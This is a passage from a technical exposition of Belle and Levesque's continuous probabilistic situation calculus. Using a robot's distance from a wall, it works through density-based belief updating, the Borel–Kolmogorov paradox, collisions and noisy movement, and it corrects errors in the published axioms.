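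No such number exists for the statement "h is a fraction". With h as the only fluent, P is .1 where x is a fraction and 0 where it is not, and every strip contains points of both kinds. The total is therefore 1 if we choose a fraction in every strip, but 0 if we choose an irrational number in every strip. In the continuous model, the robot's degree of belief that h is a fraction is thus undefined, as is its degree of belief that h is irrational.

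The *Lebesgue integral* does give an answer. It groups positions by the value of the function, instead of cutting up the interval, and multiplies each value by the size of the set where the function takes it. Here the function equals .1 on the set of fractions, which has a total length of 0, so the integral is .1 × 0 = 0, in agreement with countable additivity. Belle and Levesque note that a different formula could express the Lebesgue integral in their logic, but they kept to classical integration, so their definition of belief does not fully satisfy countable additivity.

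The logical formula can give a value even when a function has no integral, and splitting the interval can change the total. The formula always uses strips of equal width and takes the function's value at the right-hand end of each strip. Between 2 and 12 all of these points are rational, so the formula gives the integral as 1. But if we split the interval at the square root of 50, almost all the points are irrational, and the formula gives 0 for each part. This does not contradict Belle and Levesque's theorem about the formula, which guarantees the right value only for functions that have an integral. However, a designer cannot rely on the formula to reveal when a belief is undefined.

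Using the Lebesgue integral would still leave belief undefined in some theories. Belle and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Continuous Uncertainty in the Situation Calculus*, consider a starting density that is a fixed positive number at every rational number and 0 everywhere else. Its Riemann integral does not exist, so the normaliser has no value. Its Lebesgue integral is 0, so belief is still undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by 0.

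A robot at a wall is unlikely to need such statements or densities. Its tasks involve statements such as "h is at most 9" or "h is greater than 7v", which are true on one side of a line and false on the other. The line has no area, so our choice of points in the strips it crosses makes no difference, and the Riemann and Lebesgue integrals give the same degree of belief.

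## Updating on a sensor reading

When the robot's sonar returns a reading of 5, the robot must update its belief about its distance h from the wall. The usual rule for updating on a statement E is the *ratio formula*, which sets the new belief in a statement A to the old belief in "A and E" divided by the old belief in E. This works whenever E had a positive probability. But a sonar with Gaussian errors can return any real number, and each exact reading has a probability of 0 before it arrives. The probability that "h is at most 9 and the sonar reads 5" is therefore also 0, and the formula gives 0/0. Since this happens with every reading, a robot that relied on the ratio formula could never learn from its sonar.

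### Bayes' rule with densities

Bayes' rule has a version for densities that avoids the division by zero. Let f(x) be the old density of h at x, and let l(z | x) be the likelihood of reading z when h is x, which for this sonar is also a density. The new density of h after reading z is

f(x | z) = f(x) × l(z | x) / ∫ f(u) × l(z | u) du.

The rule has the same form as the discrete model's rule for weights. The denominator, called the normaliser, is the density of z before the reading arrived, which can be positive even though the probability of reading exactly z was 0.

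The rule follows from the ratio formula if we first suppose that the robot learns slightly less:

1. Suppose the robot learns only that the reading was within d of 5. This has a positive probability, so the ratio formula applies. The new belief that h is at most 9 is the integral of f(x) × (probability of such a reading when h is x) from 2 to 9, divided by the same integral from 2 to 12.
2. When d is small, the probability that the reading falls in this interval is about 2d × l(5 | x), the width of the interval times the density at its centre.
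3. The factor 2d appears in both integrals, so it cancels.
4. As d shrinks to 0, the approximation in step 2 becomes exact, and what remains is Bayes' rule for densities.

Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this derivation in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*, assuming that the densities vary continuously with the reading. The table shows the limit for a robot whose belief is uniform between 2 and 12 and whose sonar error has a standard deviation of 2 units (variance 4).

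| What the robot learns about the reading | Probability of learning this | New belief that h is at most 9 |
|---|---|---|
| It was within 1 of 5 | .185 | .971 |
| It was within .5 of 5 | .093 | .975 |
| It was within .1 of 5 | .019 | .976 |
| It was exactly 5 | 0 | .976 |

The probability in the middle column falls to 0, but the belief in the last column approaches a fixed value. In practice, a display that shows one or two decimal places gives almost the same belief as an exact reading would.

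The sonar's choice of units doesn't affect the updated belief. If it reported the time an echo takes to return instead of a distance, the density of each reading would change by a factor that depends on the reading but not on h, and this factor would cancel as 2d did. This differs from the uniform starting belief, where the choice between h and 1/h mattered.

Yan and colleagues stress that the rule starts from the reading as a quantity that could have taken many values, not from the isolated event "the reading is 5". The rule gives a new density of h for every possible reading, and the robot uses the one for the reading it gets. If we average the new beliefs over all possible readings, weighted by how probable the readings were, we must get the robot's original beliefs back. Replacing the density for one particular reading with something absurd would not change this average. But the robot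 has probability 0 of getting that exact reading, so the change would almost certainly never affect the robot.

### The conditioning theorem

The continuous model does not include Bayes' rule as an axiom. It has only the rule that multiplies p by the likelihood of each action, and the definition of Bel as a normalised integral. Belle and Levesque prove that these produce Bayes' rule for a sensing action obs(z) that measures a fluent f, under two main assumptions:

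- Sensing does not change the value of any fluent. The robot does not move by using its sonar.
- The likelihood of a reading depends only on the true value of f. They write it as Err(z, u), where z is the reading and u is the value of f.

They also assume that the robot can always carry out the sensing action, and that the statement φ concerns only f. The theorem then says

Bel(φ, do(obs(z), S₀)) = ∫ P(x, φ, S₀) × Err(z, u) dx / ∫ P(x, true, S₀) × Err(z, u) dx,

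where u is the entry for f in the vector of starting values x, and "true" stands for a statement that holds everywhere.

The proof expands the definition of Bel and simplifies it. Since sensing changes no fluent, φ holds after the reading in exactly those candidates where it held before. By the rule for p, each candidate's density after the reading is its starting density times Err(z, u). The same steps with φ replaced by "true" give the denominator.

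In their example, h is uniform between 2 and 12, the sonar's error variance is 4, and the reading is 5. The robot's belief that h is at most 9 was .7. It becomes

Bel(h ≤ 9, do(sonar(5), S₀)) = ∫₂⁹ .1 × N(5 − x; 0, 4) dx / ∫₂¹² .1 × N(5 − x; 0, 4) dx ≈ .0910 / .0933 ≈ .976.

The new density is a bell curve centred on 5 and cut off below 2 and above 12. About 7% of the full curve lies below 2, where the robot's belief was already 0, and normalising spreads that amount over the remaining positions. A second reading of 5 multiplies the density by the same likelihood again, which narrows the curve to a variance of 2 and raises the belief to about .998. Belle and Levesque print these two results as .97 and .99, apparently truncating instead of rounding.

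The robot also has a sideways position v, but the reading does not change its beliefs about v. The two coordinates were independent before the reading, and the sonar's error depends only on h, so the integral over v is the same in the numerator and the denominator.

A more precise sensor has a much larger effect. Belle and Levesque find that, with an error variance of .25, a reading of 5.3 raises the belief that h is between 5 and 5.5 from .05 to about .38. A further reading of 5.6 brings the belief that h is between 4.5 and 6.5 to .99.

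### When a reading depends on more than one fluent

Many real sensors break the second assumption. The model still defines belief in these cases, because the rule for p accepts any likelihood axiom, but the robot then learns about more than the quantity the sensor measures. For example, suppose the robot has the sonar whose error variance is 1 in ordinary temperatures and 16 below freezing. It knows that h is 5 and believes to degree .5 that it is freezing. A reading of 8 raises its belief in freezing to about .94, because that reading would be very unusual in ordinary temperatures. A reading of 5 lowers the belief to .2.

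In *A Logical Theory of Robot Localization*, Belle and Levesque describe a sonar whose readings depend on the robot's position, its heading and the layout of the building. The robot stands beside a wall with three open doorways, each 1 unit wide. A second wall runs parallel to the first, 5 units further from the robot. The readings centre on the distance to the near wall if the sonar's signal hits it, and on the distance to the far wall if the signal passes through a doorway.

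Suppose the robot knows that it is 1 unit from the near wall and facing it squarely, and its density for position along the wall is uniform over 10 units. Its belief that it is in front of a doorway is .3. If the sonar has an error variance of 1 and reads 6, this belief rises above .9999. The sonar measures the distance ahead, but its reading also changes the robot's belief about its position along the wall. The density is now concentrated in three separate stretches, because the robot still cannot tell which doorway it is facing.

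### A sensor with two readings

Belle and Levesque also describe a crude sensor that reports only "close" or "far" instead of a number from a continuous range. The likelihood of "close" is 2/3 if h is at most 3, and 1/3 otherwise. These likelihoods are ordinary probabilities, so "close" has a positive probability and the ratio formula would work too.

With h uniform between 2 and 12, the normaliser after "close" is 1 × .1 × 2/3 for the stretch from 2 to 3 plus 9 × .1 × 1/3 for the stretch from 3 to 12, which totals 11/30. The numerator for "h is at most 4" is .1 × 2/3 + .1 × 1/3, or 1/10. The belief that h is at most 4 therefore rises from .2 to 3/11, or about .27. The increase is small because the wall is far away over most of the range, and the sensor often reports "close" even then.

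There is a mistake in the printed description of this sensor. The likelihood of "far" is 4/5 if h is at least 4, and 1/5 otherwise. Since the sensor always returns one of its two readings, the likelihoods of "close" and "far" should add up to 1 for every h, but they never do:

| Distance h | Likelihood of "close" | Likelihood of "far" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 2/3 | 1/5 | 13/15 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 8/15 |
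| 4 or more | 1/3 | 4/5 | 17/15 |

A total below 1 could mean that the sensor sometimes returns nothing, but a total above 1 can't be explained that way. The value of 3/11 is still correct for any sensor with the stated likelihoods of "close". "Close" raises the belief that h is at most 4 to .27, and "far" lowers it to about .06. If we take the likelihoods of "close" as given, the readings have probabilities of 11/30 and 19/30, so the robot's belief after the reading would average about .14, although it is .2 now. If the likelihood of "far" is instead 1/3 up to 3 and 2/3 beyond, "far" lowers the belief only to 3/19, and the average is .2, as it should be.

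Their window sensor has a milder version of the same problem. The likelihoods of its two readings add up to 1.1 when the window is open and .9 when it is closed. Multiplying the likelihoods of the reading "open" by .8 and those of the reading "closed" by 1.2 makes both totals 1. These factors cancel during normalisation, so the printed axiom leads to the same beliefs as a sensor whose likelihoods add up to 1. No such pair of factors exists for the close/far sensor.

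The model's axioms about p don't rule out either mistake, because they do not require the likelihoods of the possible readings to add up to 1, so the designer has to check this separately. In the sonar axiom, too, negative readings have a likelihood of 0, so with an error variance of 4 the likelihoods integrate to only .84 when h is 2. This is harmless if the sonar returns nothing in the remaining cases, but not if it always returns a positive number.

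### A sensor without errors

The update fails if we model a perfect sensor by setting the likelihood of reading z to 1 when h is exactly z and 0 otherwise. After a reading of 5, the density is still .1 at h = 5 and 0 everywhere else. Its integral is 0, so the normaliser is 0 and Bel is undefined for every statement.

Belle and Levesque accept this result. They note that a normaliser of 0 corresponds to learning something that had probability 0, and say that belief should then have no value. That is reasonable for a reading the robot had ruled out, such as exactly 13, but less so for a reading of 5, since the robot knew that its perfect sensor would return some such number.

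The problem does not affect perfect sensors with only a few possible readings. A sensor that reads "close" exactly when h is at most 3 leaves the robot with a uniform belief between 2 and 3 after that reading. A sensor that rounds h to one decimal place reads 5.0 for every h between 4.95 and 5.05, and the robot's belief becomes uniform over that interval. Adding a tiny error to the sensor also avoids the problem. If the error has a standard deviation of .01, a reading of 5 leaves the robot practically certain that h is within .05 of 5.

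A designer who wants to model a perfect sensor exactly needs a more general form of conditional belief. With a perfect sensor, h and the reading always lie on a line, so they have no joint density, just like the position of the robot on a rail. Yan and colleagues point out that a conditional *distribution* exists even when joint densities do not. Here it assigns probability 1 to h = 5 and leaves the belief about v unchanged. To express this, Belle and Levesque's definition would have to evaluate the density at h = 5 and integrate only over the other fluents.

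Another response is that a robot can never receive an exact real number. A program can confirm from finitely many digits that a reading is strictly between 4.95 and 5.05, but not that it is exactly 5. Di Gianantonio and Edalat (2025), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Conditional Probability and Bayesian Updating in Programming*, start from a proof by Ackerman and colleagues that classical conditional probability is not computable, even in simple cases with continuous distributions. They show that conditioning becomes computable when it is restricted to events that a program can confirm in this way.

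### Learning that two coordinates are equal

It is at least clear what the robot should believe after a perfect reading of h, but not after it learns an exact relation between two coordinates. Suppose the robot is in a square room 1 unit wide, and its distance x from the west wall and distance y from the south wall are independent and uniform. It learns that x = y, so it must be on the diagonal from the southwest corner to the northeast corner. How strongly should it believe that x is greater than 1/2?

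The diagonal has no area, so the ratio formula gives 0/0. We can try the method that worked for the sonar and replace the diagonal with a thin region around it, but there is more than one way to do so:

- **Difference.** The statement x = y is the same as x − y = 0. The positions where x − y is within d of 0 form a band of constant width along the diagonal. Exactly half of this band lies where x is greater than 1/2, whatever d is, so the belief is 1/2.
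- **Ratio.** The statement x = y is also the same as y/x = 1, apart from the corner where both are 0. The positions where y/x is within d of 1 form a wedge that starts at the southwest corner and widens in proportion to x. The belief that x is greater than 1/2 is about .738 when d is .1 and about .749 when d is .01, and it approaches 3/4.

The wedge gives a density of 2x along the diagonal, and the integral of 2x from 1/2 to 1 is 3/4. This is the *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, in which learning the same fact seems to justify two different beliefs. The original example is a point chosen uniformly on a sphere. Easwaran's *Conditional Probabilities* explains that if we learn which line of longitude the point is on, our belief should be concentrated near the equator, because neighbouring lines of longitude are furthest apart there. If we learn instead that the point is on the equator, as one line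 of latitude among others, our belief should be uniform along it. But any great circle can be the equator or a pair of longitude lines, depending on where we put the poles.

The ambiguity disappears once we know how the robot learned that x = y. If an instrument compares the distances to the two walls and reports the difference, with an error of the same typical size everywhere, a reading of 0 leads to 1/2. If a camera in the southwest corner measures the robot's direction, a reading of 45 degrees leads to 3/4 as the camera's error shrinks. A small error in direction covers more floor far from the corner than close to it, so more of the positions that fit the reading are far away. The designer has to state a likelihood for each instrument anyway, and that likelihood determines whether the positions that fit the reading form a band or a wedge. Given only a perfect sensor for "x = y" and no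 further information, the continuous model leaves belief undefined rather than choosing between 1/2 and 3/4.

Averaging over the possible readings confirms that neither answer would suit both instruments. Before the camera reports, the robot's belief that x is greater than 1/2 is 1/2. The beliefs that the wedge rule gives for the directions the camera could report also average 1/2. If the robot instead spread its belief evenly along whichever line the camera indicated, which would give 1/2 on the diagonal, the average would be about .33. Before seeing any evidence, the robot would then expect its belief to fall.

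We may also know that x = y without a sensor reading, for example because the robot runs on a rail along the diagonal. We then describe its position with a density along the rail, which a density over the whole room does not determine.

### Does conditional belief depend on the question?

Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933, concluded that it makes no sense to condition on an isolated statement of probability 0. We have to treat the statement as a member of a *partition*, a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. The possible values of x − y form one partition of the robot's room, and those of y/x form another. Conditional probability then depends on the statement we are asking about, the statement we have learned, and the partition that the learned statement belongs to.

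*The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) argues that this formal answer is incomplete, because some partitions satisfy Kolmogorov's definition yet give probability 0 to the statement one has just learned. It adds that ruling out such cases seems to require Émile Borel's more concrete condition, that events of probability 0 should approximate events of positive probability. The intervals around the sonar's reading meet this condition. Easwaran replies that the problem comes from translating the partition into the formal theory incorrectly, and that it cannot arise for the possible values of a numerical quantity such as a sensor reading.

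Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld reject the extra dependence. They object that a statistician who is told that two quantities are equal must be able to say what follows, whatever partition the information came from. Easwaran, who sides with Kolmogorov, answers that evidence of this kind comes from an experiment, and an experiment has a definite set of possible results. This matters even in finite cases. Suppose two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed. C asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names A. If C conditions on "A will be executed", C's chance of survival seems to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. But the relevant alternatives are the guard's possible answers, and the guard could not have named C. If the guard would choose at random when both A and B are going to die, C's chance is still 1/3.

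Rescorla (2015), in *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, also defends Kolmogorov, but compares the paradox to Gottlob Frege's puzzle about names. Someone can rationally believe that the evening star is bright and doubt that the morning star is, although both are Venus. Rescorla argues that how an agent represents an event can likewise rationally affect the agent's degrees of belief. Easwaran is not convinced, because the two conditional probabilities still differ when everyone knows that "x − y = 0" and "y/x = 1" describe the same positions. The example of the two instruments supports Easwaran. Even if the robot knows that both readings place it on the same diagonal, it should respond to them differently because their errors differ.

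A rival tradition treats conditional probability as basic. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio formula is neither a definition of conditional probability nor an adequate analysis of it, because many conditional probabilities have obvious values where the formula gives none. For example, the sensor axioms state how likely each reading is if h is exactly 5, although "h = 5" has probability 0. The designer states these likelihoods directly instead of calculating them with the ratio formula, so the continuous model already takes some conditional probabilities as given.

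Karl Popper worked out a theory of this kind in the 1950s. For each pair of statements A and B, a *Popper function* gives the probability of A given B, and B may itself have probability 0 as long as it is not a contradiction or treated like one. Suppose a language has only two basic statements, "x is greater than 1/2" and "x = y", with probabilities of 1/2 and 0. Easwaran notes that in a case like this, Popper's axioms allow the first to have any probability given the second. The designer could choose 1/2, 3/4 or any other value as part of the robot's starting beliefs, but the robot would have to use that value however it learned that x = y.

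Using a single value can violate *conglomerability*. Under this intuitive principle, if every possible result of an experiment would give the robot a belief of at least 2/3 in some statement, its belief should already be at least 2/3. Easwaran illustrates the failure with de Finetti's fair lottery, where the probability of an even ticket is intuitively 1/2. We can sort all the tickets into groups of three, each with two even numbers and one odd. Whichever group the robot learns the winner is in, its belief that the winner is even becomes 2/3, so it can predict the change before it learns anything, much as it could with Dubins's beacon. De Finetti's lottery violates countable additivity, but Easwaran cites later results in which conglomerability also fails for countably additive beliefs about uncountably many possibilities, if conditional probability does not depend on a partition.

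Kolmogorov's approach keeps conglomerability for beliefs about ordinary numerical quantities, but it does not quite reduce conditional beliefs to unconditional ones. The same unconditional beliefs allow different versions of the conditional beliefs, which can differ only on a set of readings with total probability 0. When the robot's beliefs have a continuous density, that density determines one natural version. Easwaran knows of no general rule for choosing a version in other cases, and concludes that conditional probability is in some sense at least as fundamental as unconditional probability.

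Others look for a rule that gives a unique answer without a partition. *The lion in the attic* (2020) proposes one based only on the geometry of the space, and *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) uses entropy instead. For the robot in the square room, the geometric rule would spread belief evenly along the diagonal, giving a probability of 1/2 that x is greater than 1/2. Yan and colleagues object to geometric solutions because the probability of an event should not depend on how we place it in a Euclidean space. A more practical reason to doubt the geometric rule is that a robot that trusts its camera's reading of 45 degrees should have a degree of belief close to 3/4 that x is greater than 1/2, however precise the camera becomes.

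## How movement changes a density

A sonar reading changes the robot's beliefs but not its distance from the wall. When the robot moves, that distance changes, so every candidate position has to move too. In the continuous model, the successor state axiom for h and the definition of Bel together determine the new belief.

### Exact moves and imaging

If the robot always moves exactly the intended distance, each situation's density carries over unchanged to its successor. Bacchus and colleagues compare this to *imaging*, a rule that David Lewis proposed in 1976. Imaging on a statement moves the probability of each world where the statement is false to the most similar world where it is true. Worlds where the statement is already true keep the probability they had.

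Conditioning, the rule for sensor readings, instead removes the probability of the false worlds and scales up what remains. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, defend the common view that conditioning corresponds to learning more about an unchanged world, while imaging corresponds to recording a change in the world.

The robot at the wall illustrates both. Its belief about h is uniform between 2 and 12, and it could become certain that h is at most 8 in two ways. An operator could tell it so, or it could drive towards the wall until it is 8 units away, staying where it is if it starts closer than that, without noticing how far it has driven.

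| Statement | Belief at the start | After hearing that h ≤ 8 | After driving to within 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is between 2 and 3 | .1 | .17 | .1 |
| h is between 7 and 8 | .1 | .17 | .5 |
| h is exactly 8 | 0 | 0 | .4 |

The operator's message rules out the positions beyond 8, and their probability goes to the remaining positions in proportion to what those already had. Driving doesn't rule out any starting position. If the robot started anywhere from 8 to 12, it is now at 8, so that single point gets all of the .4 that was spread over those positions.

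An ordinary move is only loosely a case of imaging, because it shifts every situation, even those where the resulting statement was already true. The successor state axiom also determines where each situation goes, so there is no need to judge which worlds are most similar.

### Moving across open floor

If the robot moves exactly 1 unit towards the wall, its uniform belief shifts from the range 2 to 12 to the range 1 to 11. Its belief that h is at most 9 rises from .7 to .8, as it did with ten candidates. The shift also affects what the robot concludes from later readings. With the crude sensor that reports "close" or "far", its belief that h is at most 4 was 3/11 after a reading of "close". If it moves 1 unit first, that belief is 5/12 after the same reading.

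Similarly, moving 3.5 units sideways shifts the bell curve for the position v by 3.5. The belief that v is at most 1.5 after the move therefore equals the earlier belief that v was at most −2, which is about .31. Driving towards the wall does not change any belief about v, because the successor state axiom for v does not include that action.

On open floor, a robot can undo an exact move. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a robot moves back 2 units, gets a sensor reading of 9 for its position, and moves forward 2 units. Its beliefs are then the same as if it had stayed put and gotten a reading of 11.

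Some exact moves change the height of the density as well as its location. Suppose an action takes the robot halfway to the wall, wherever it starts. The range from 2 to 12 shrinks to the range from 1 to 6, so the density of the current distance doubles to .2. But p is still .1 for every situation in the range, because p is a density over *starting* distances. To find the belief that h is now at most 3, we integrate .1 over the starting distances from 2 to 6, which gives .4. If we mistook p for the density of the current distance, we would integrate .1 from 1 to 3 and get .2.

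### Stopping at the wall

Now suppose the robot, with its original belief, tries to move 4 units towards the wall. If it started more than 4 units away, it ends up 4 units closer. If it started anywhere from 2 to 4, the wall stops it and h is 0. The belief that it is touching the wall is therefore

Bel(h = 0, do(move(4), S₀)) = ∫₂⁴ .1 dx = .2.

Other beliefs follow in the same way, by finding the starting distances that make a statement true after the move.

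| Statement after the move | Starting distances that make it true | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 2 to 4 | .2 |
| h = 2 | 6 only | 0 |
| h ≤ 2 | 2 to 6 | .4 |
| h ≤ 3 | 2 to 7 | .5 |
| h ≤ 5 | 2 to 9 | .7 |

The move has turned a continuous distribution into a mixed one, with an atom of .2 at the wall and a density of .1 from there to 8 units away. No density relative to length can describe the atom, because a single point has no length. The designer could use another reference measure that adds 1 to the length of any set containing the wall's position, h = 0. Relative to that measure, the density is .2 at the wall and .1 over the rest of the 8 units. But if the robot then backs off 4 units, the atom moves to h = 4, and the designer needs a new reference measure.

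The continuous model avoids the problem because it integrates over starting distances, where the density is still .1 from 2 to 12. Probability theorists call the resulting distribution a *pushforward*, in which the new probability of a set is the old probability of all the states that the action sends into it. Belle and Levesque wrote in 2014 that, to the best of their knowledge, none of the other probabilistic formalisms they discussed, such as Kalman filters, had treated changes like this one. The mathematics was standard, and their contribution was to derive the result from the same axiom that describes how the robot moves.

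The model can handle an atom that an action creates, but not one in the starting belief. Later logics remove this restriction. For example, *Actions, Continuous Distributions and Meta-Beliefs* (Belle, 2023) defines beliefs about noisy actions and sensors over discrete, continuous and mixed distributions.

### What a collision does to later beliefs

Collisions make the order of moves important. If the robot moves 4 units towards the wall and then 4 units away, the atom formed at the wall shifts with the second move, and the robot's belief that h is exactly 4 is .2. If it moves away first, its belief shifts to the range from 6 to 16 and then back to the range from 2 to 12. No candidate reaches the wall, so the belief that h is exactly 4 remains 0.

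The robot can use the wall to find out exactly where it is. If it tries to move 12 units towards the wall, every candidate position ends at h = 0, so its belief that it is touching the wall is 1. If it then backs off exactly 5 units, it believes to degree 1 that h is 5, a certainty its noisy sonar could not have given it.

Once an atom exists, however, a noisy reading can raise its probability. Suppose the robot has moved 4 units towards the wall and its sonar, with an error variance of 1, reads 0. The atom's unnormalised weight is .2 times the likelihood .399, or about .080. The rest of the range contributes the integral of .1 times the likelihood, or .05. The belief that h is 0 rises from .2 to about .61, and a second reading of 0 raises it to about .69. But the robot cannot learn from these readings where between 2 and 4 it started, because all of those starting distances now put it at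 the same distance from the wall and give every reading the same likelihood.

After the collision, the robot can also update its belief using a perfect contact sensor. If the sensor reports contact, the robot becomes certain that h is 0. The normaliser is .2, so the belief is defined, unlike after a perfect distance reading, when the normaliser was 0. If the sensor reports no contact, the belief becomes uniform between 0 and 8, with a density of .125.

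These results assume that the wall stops the robot partway through its move. The designer could instead write a precondition that makes move(4) impossible when h is less than 4. The rule for p would then give every candidate closer than 4 units a density of 0 after the move. The robot would end with the same uniform belief as after a report of no contact, and its belief that h is at most 3 would be .375 instead of .5. The two theories differ because the robot learns from a completed move only if the move could have been impossible.

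Moving can also change how well a sensor works. Belle and Levesque give the robot a GPS device whose readings of v are on average 2 units too low when h is less than 2. Suppose the robot moves 4 units towards the wall and the device reports that h is 1 and v is 0. The robot's belief that v is within 1 unit of 0 rises only from about .20 to about .25. An unbiased device would have raised it to about .70. Belle and Levesque print a belief of almost 0 for the biased device, but this does not follow from their axioms.

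### Intended and actual distance

For wheels that slip, the continuous model borrows the discrete model's two-number description of a move. In move(x, y), the robot intends to cover x units but actually covers y, which it cannot observe. In Belle and Levesque's example, the error follows a bell curve with variance 1:

l(move(x, y), s) = N(y − x; 0, 1).

The theory also has to specify which actions the robot might have performed, given what it can observe. Belle and Levesque specify these with a predicate called Alt, for "alternative". If the robot performs move(3, 3.1), the alternatives are move(3, z) for every real number z. The alternative with z = 2.9 is quite likely, and the one with z = 9 is extremely unlikely. A designer who knows a bound on the error can restrict z accordingly. A sonar reading has no alternative except itself, because the robot sees the number.

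The definition of Bel now needs a second integral, over the possible outcomes of the move:

Bel(φ, do(a, S₀)) = (1/γ) ∫ ∫ P(x, z, φ, do(a, S₀)) dz dx.

Here z is the distance covered, and P now includes the likelihood of covering that distance. Each further noisy move adds another integral, while a sonar reading adds only a sum with a single term.

The printed axioms contain a gap at this point. In Belle and Levesque's rule for p, a situation has a positive density after the robot performs action a only if its own last action is also a. If the robot has performed move(3, 3.1), the rule therefore gives a density of 0 to every situation that ends in move(3, 2.9) or any other alternative. Only z = 3.1 contributes to the inner integral, so the integral is 0 and belief is undefined. Their worked examples use the rule they evidently intended, in which

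p(do(b, s′), do(a, s)) = p(s′, s) × l(b, s′)

for every alternative b to a that is possible in s′. Bacchus and colleagues had already built this into their own rule for p. They have a predicate for actions that the agent cannot tell apart, and their rule gives positive weight to the results of all such actions.

Bacchus and colleagues' version is also more flexible, because it allows the alternatives to an action to be of different types. In Belle and Levesque's theory they must all be of the same type, so a robot that tries to move cannot unlock a door by mistake. When Bacchus and colleagues' agent drops a fragile object, it performs either "drop and break", with a likelihood of .8, or "drop without breaking", and cannot tell which. A designer using Belle and Levesque's theory could describe this case with a single drop action that takes the outcome as an extra argument. But Bacchus and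 colleagues need Golog, a programming language built on the situation calculus, to express that the robot chooses x while y is left to chance. Belle and Levesque can work out the robot's later beliefs without it.

### How belief spreads

Far from the wall, the double integral has a simple form. If f is the old density of h and the robot tries to move x units towards the wall, the new density at a distance t is

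g(t) = ∫ f(t + z) × N(z − x; 0, σ²) dz.

To end at t after covering z, the robot must have started at t + z. The formula multiplies the density there by the likelihood of covering z, and adds up the results for every z. This is a *convolution*, the standard way to find the distribution of a sum of two independent quantities, here the old position and the distance covered. Bacchus and colleagues derive the same formula for the discrete model, with a sum instead of an integral.

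In Belle and Levesque's example, h is uniform between 10 and 12, with a density of .5. The robot tries to back off 2 units but actually moves 2.01. In some versions, it then tries to return 2 units but moves 2.9. In others, it uses a sonar with an error variance of .25.

| What the robot does | Statement | Belief with exact wheels | Belief with noisy wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs off 2 | h ≥ 11 | 1 | .959 |
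| Backs off 2, returns 2 | h ≥ 10 | 1 | .743 |
| Backs off 2, reads 11.5 | h ≥ 11 | 1 | .946 |
| Backs off 2, reads 11.5, reads 12.6 | h ≥ 11 | 1 | above .999 |

Belle and Levesque print .95, .74, .94 and .99, again without rounding. The first value is the probability that the robot ends at least 11 units away, averaged over all starting distances from 10 to 12. If the robot starts at 10, the wheels have to cover at least 1 of the intended 2 units, which has a probability of about .84. If it starts at 12, it ends below 11 only if it moves more than 1 unit in the wrong direction, so the probability is about .999.

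The actual distances of 2.01 and 2.9 do not affect any of these beliefs, because the robot cannot observe them. After the two moves, the robot is 0.89 units closer to the wall than when it started, but its belief is still centred on 11.

Convolution adds variances, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. The uniform belief has a variance of 1/3, which grows to 4/3 after the first move and 7/3 after the second. The standard deviation goes from about .58 to 1.15 and then 1.53. It would have stayed at .58 if the wheels had moved the robot exactly as commanded.

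The reading of 11.5 cuts the standard deviation from 1.15 to less than .5, so the robot has a much better idea of where it is. But it also slightly lowers the robot's belief that h is at least 11, because the robot expected to be about 13 units away and the reading puts it closer to the wall.

Over a long journey, degrees of belief narrow down a robot's position more than knowledge does. Bacchus and colleagues show that if each move can be off by up to b units, a robot that knew its position will know it only to within b units after one move and 2b after two. After 100 moves with errors of up to 1 unit, it knows its position only to within 100 units. But if the errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, its belief has a standard deviation of only about 5.8 units, because positive and negative errors tend to cancel.

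The robot's uncertainty after a journey depends on how the designer describes the error in each move. With a variance of 1 for every move, a single move of 10 units gives a standard deviation of 1, while ten moves of 1 unit give about 3.2. Bacchus and colleagues also suggest an axiom in which the standard deviation is proportional to the intended distance. If the factor is 0.1, the single long move again gives 1, but the ten short moves give only 0.32. A robot with this axiom could become more certain of its position by dividing its journey into smaller commands. Making the *variance* proportional to distance avoids this, because the total variance is the same however the robot divides the journey.

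Convolution applies only when the error does not depend on where the robot is. Bacchus and colleagues describe wheels whose error has a standard deviation of 2.4 on a slippery surface and 0.5 elsewhere. If part of the floor is slippery, the candidate positions there spread out more than the others, and no single convolution describes the result. The double integral still works because it multiplies the density at each starting position by the likelihood that applies there.

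Noise can also spread out an atom. Suppose the robot makes its exact move of 4 into the wall, then backs off 4 units on wheels with an error variance of 1. The atom of .2 spreads into a bell curve around h = 4, so the belief that h is exactly 4 is 0 again. The belief that h is within 1 unit of 4 is about .24, compared with .3 for exact wheels. The wall can still create an atom when the wheels are noisy. If the robot starts with uniform belief between 2 and 12 and makes the first move of 4 on the noisy wheels, its belief that it is touching the wall is still about .2.

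### Closing a window

The same method covers actions with a finite number of outcomes. In Belle and Levesque's example of the wall with a window, the robot starts with a belief of .4 that the window is closed. Moving 1 unit towards the wall does not change that belief. The robot then tries to close the window. Its action has two arguments, the state it intends and the state that results, and they agree with probability .75. Since there are only two outcomes, the definition of Bel sums over them instead of integrating. The robot's belief that the window is closed becomes

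(.6 × .75) + (.4 × .75) = .75.

The first term covers the case where the window was open, and the second covers the case where it was already closed. The starting belief of .4 doesn't affect the result, because the action sets the window's state whatever it was before. If the action instead switched the window to its opposite state with probability .75, the robot's belief would be (.6 × .75) + (.4 × .25), or .55.

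In this model, a failed attempt to close the window leaves it open, even if it was closed before. So a robot that was already .9 sure that the window was closed would become less sure by trying to close it. It seems more natural for a failed attempt to leave the window as it was. The designer can express this by changing the successor state axiom, and the robot's belief that the window is closed after the attempt is then .4 + (.6 × .75), or .85.

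The robot next looks at the window with a sensor that reports "closed" with likelihood .7 if the window is closed and .3 if it is open. In Belle and Levesque's version, a report of "closed" raises the belief from .75 to

(.75 × .7) / (.75 × .7 + .25 × .3) = .875.

If failed attempts leave the window as it was, the same report raises the belief from .85 to about .93.

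## Computing belief over many steps and using it in a program

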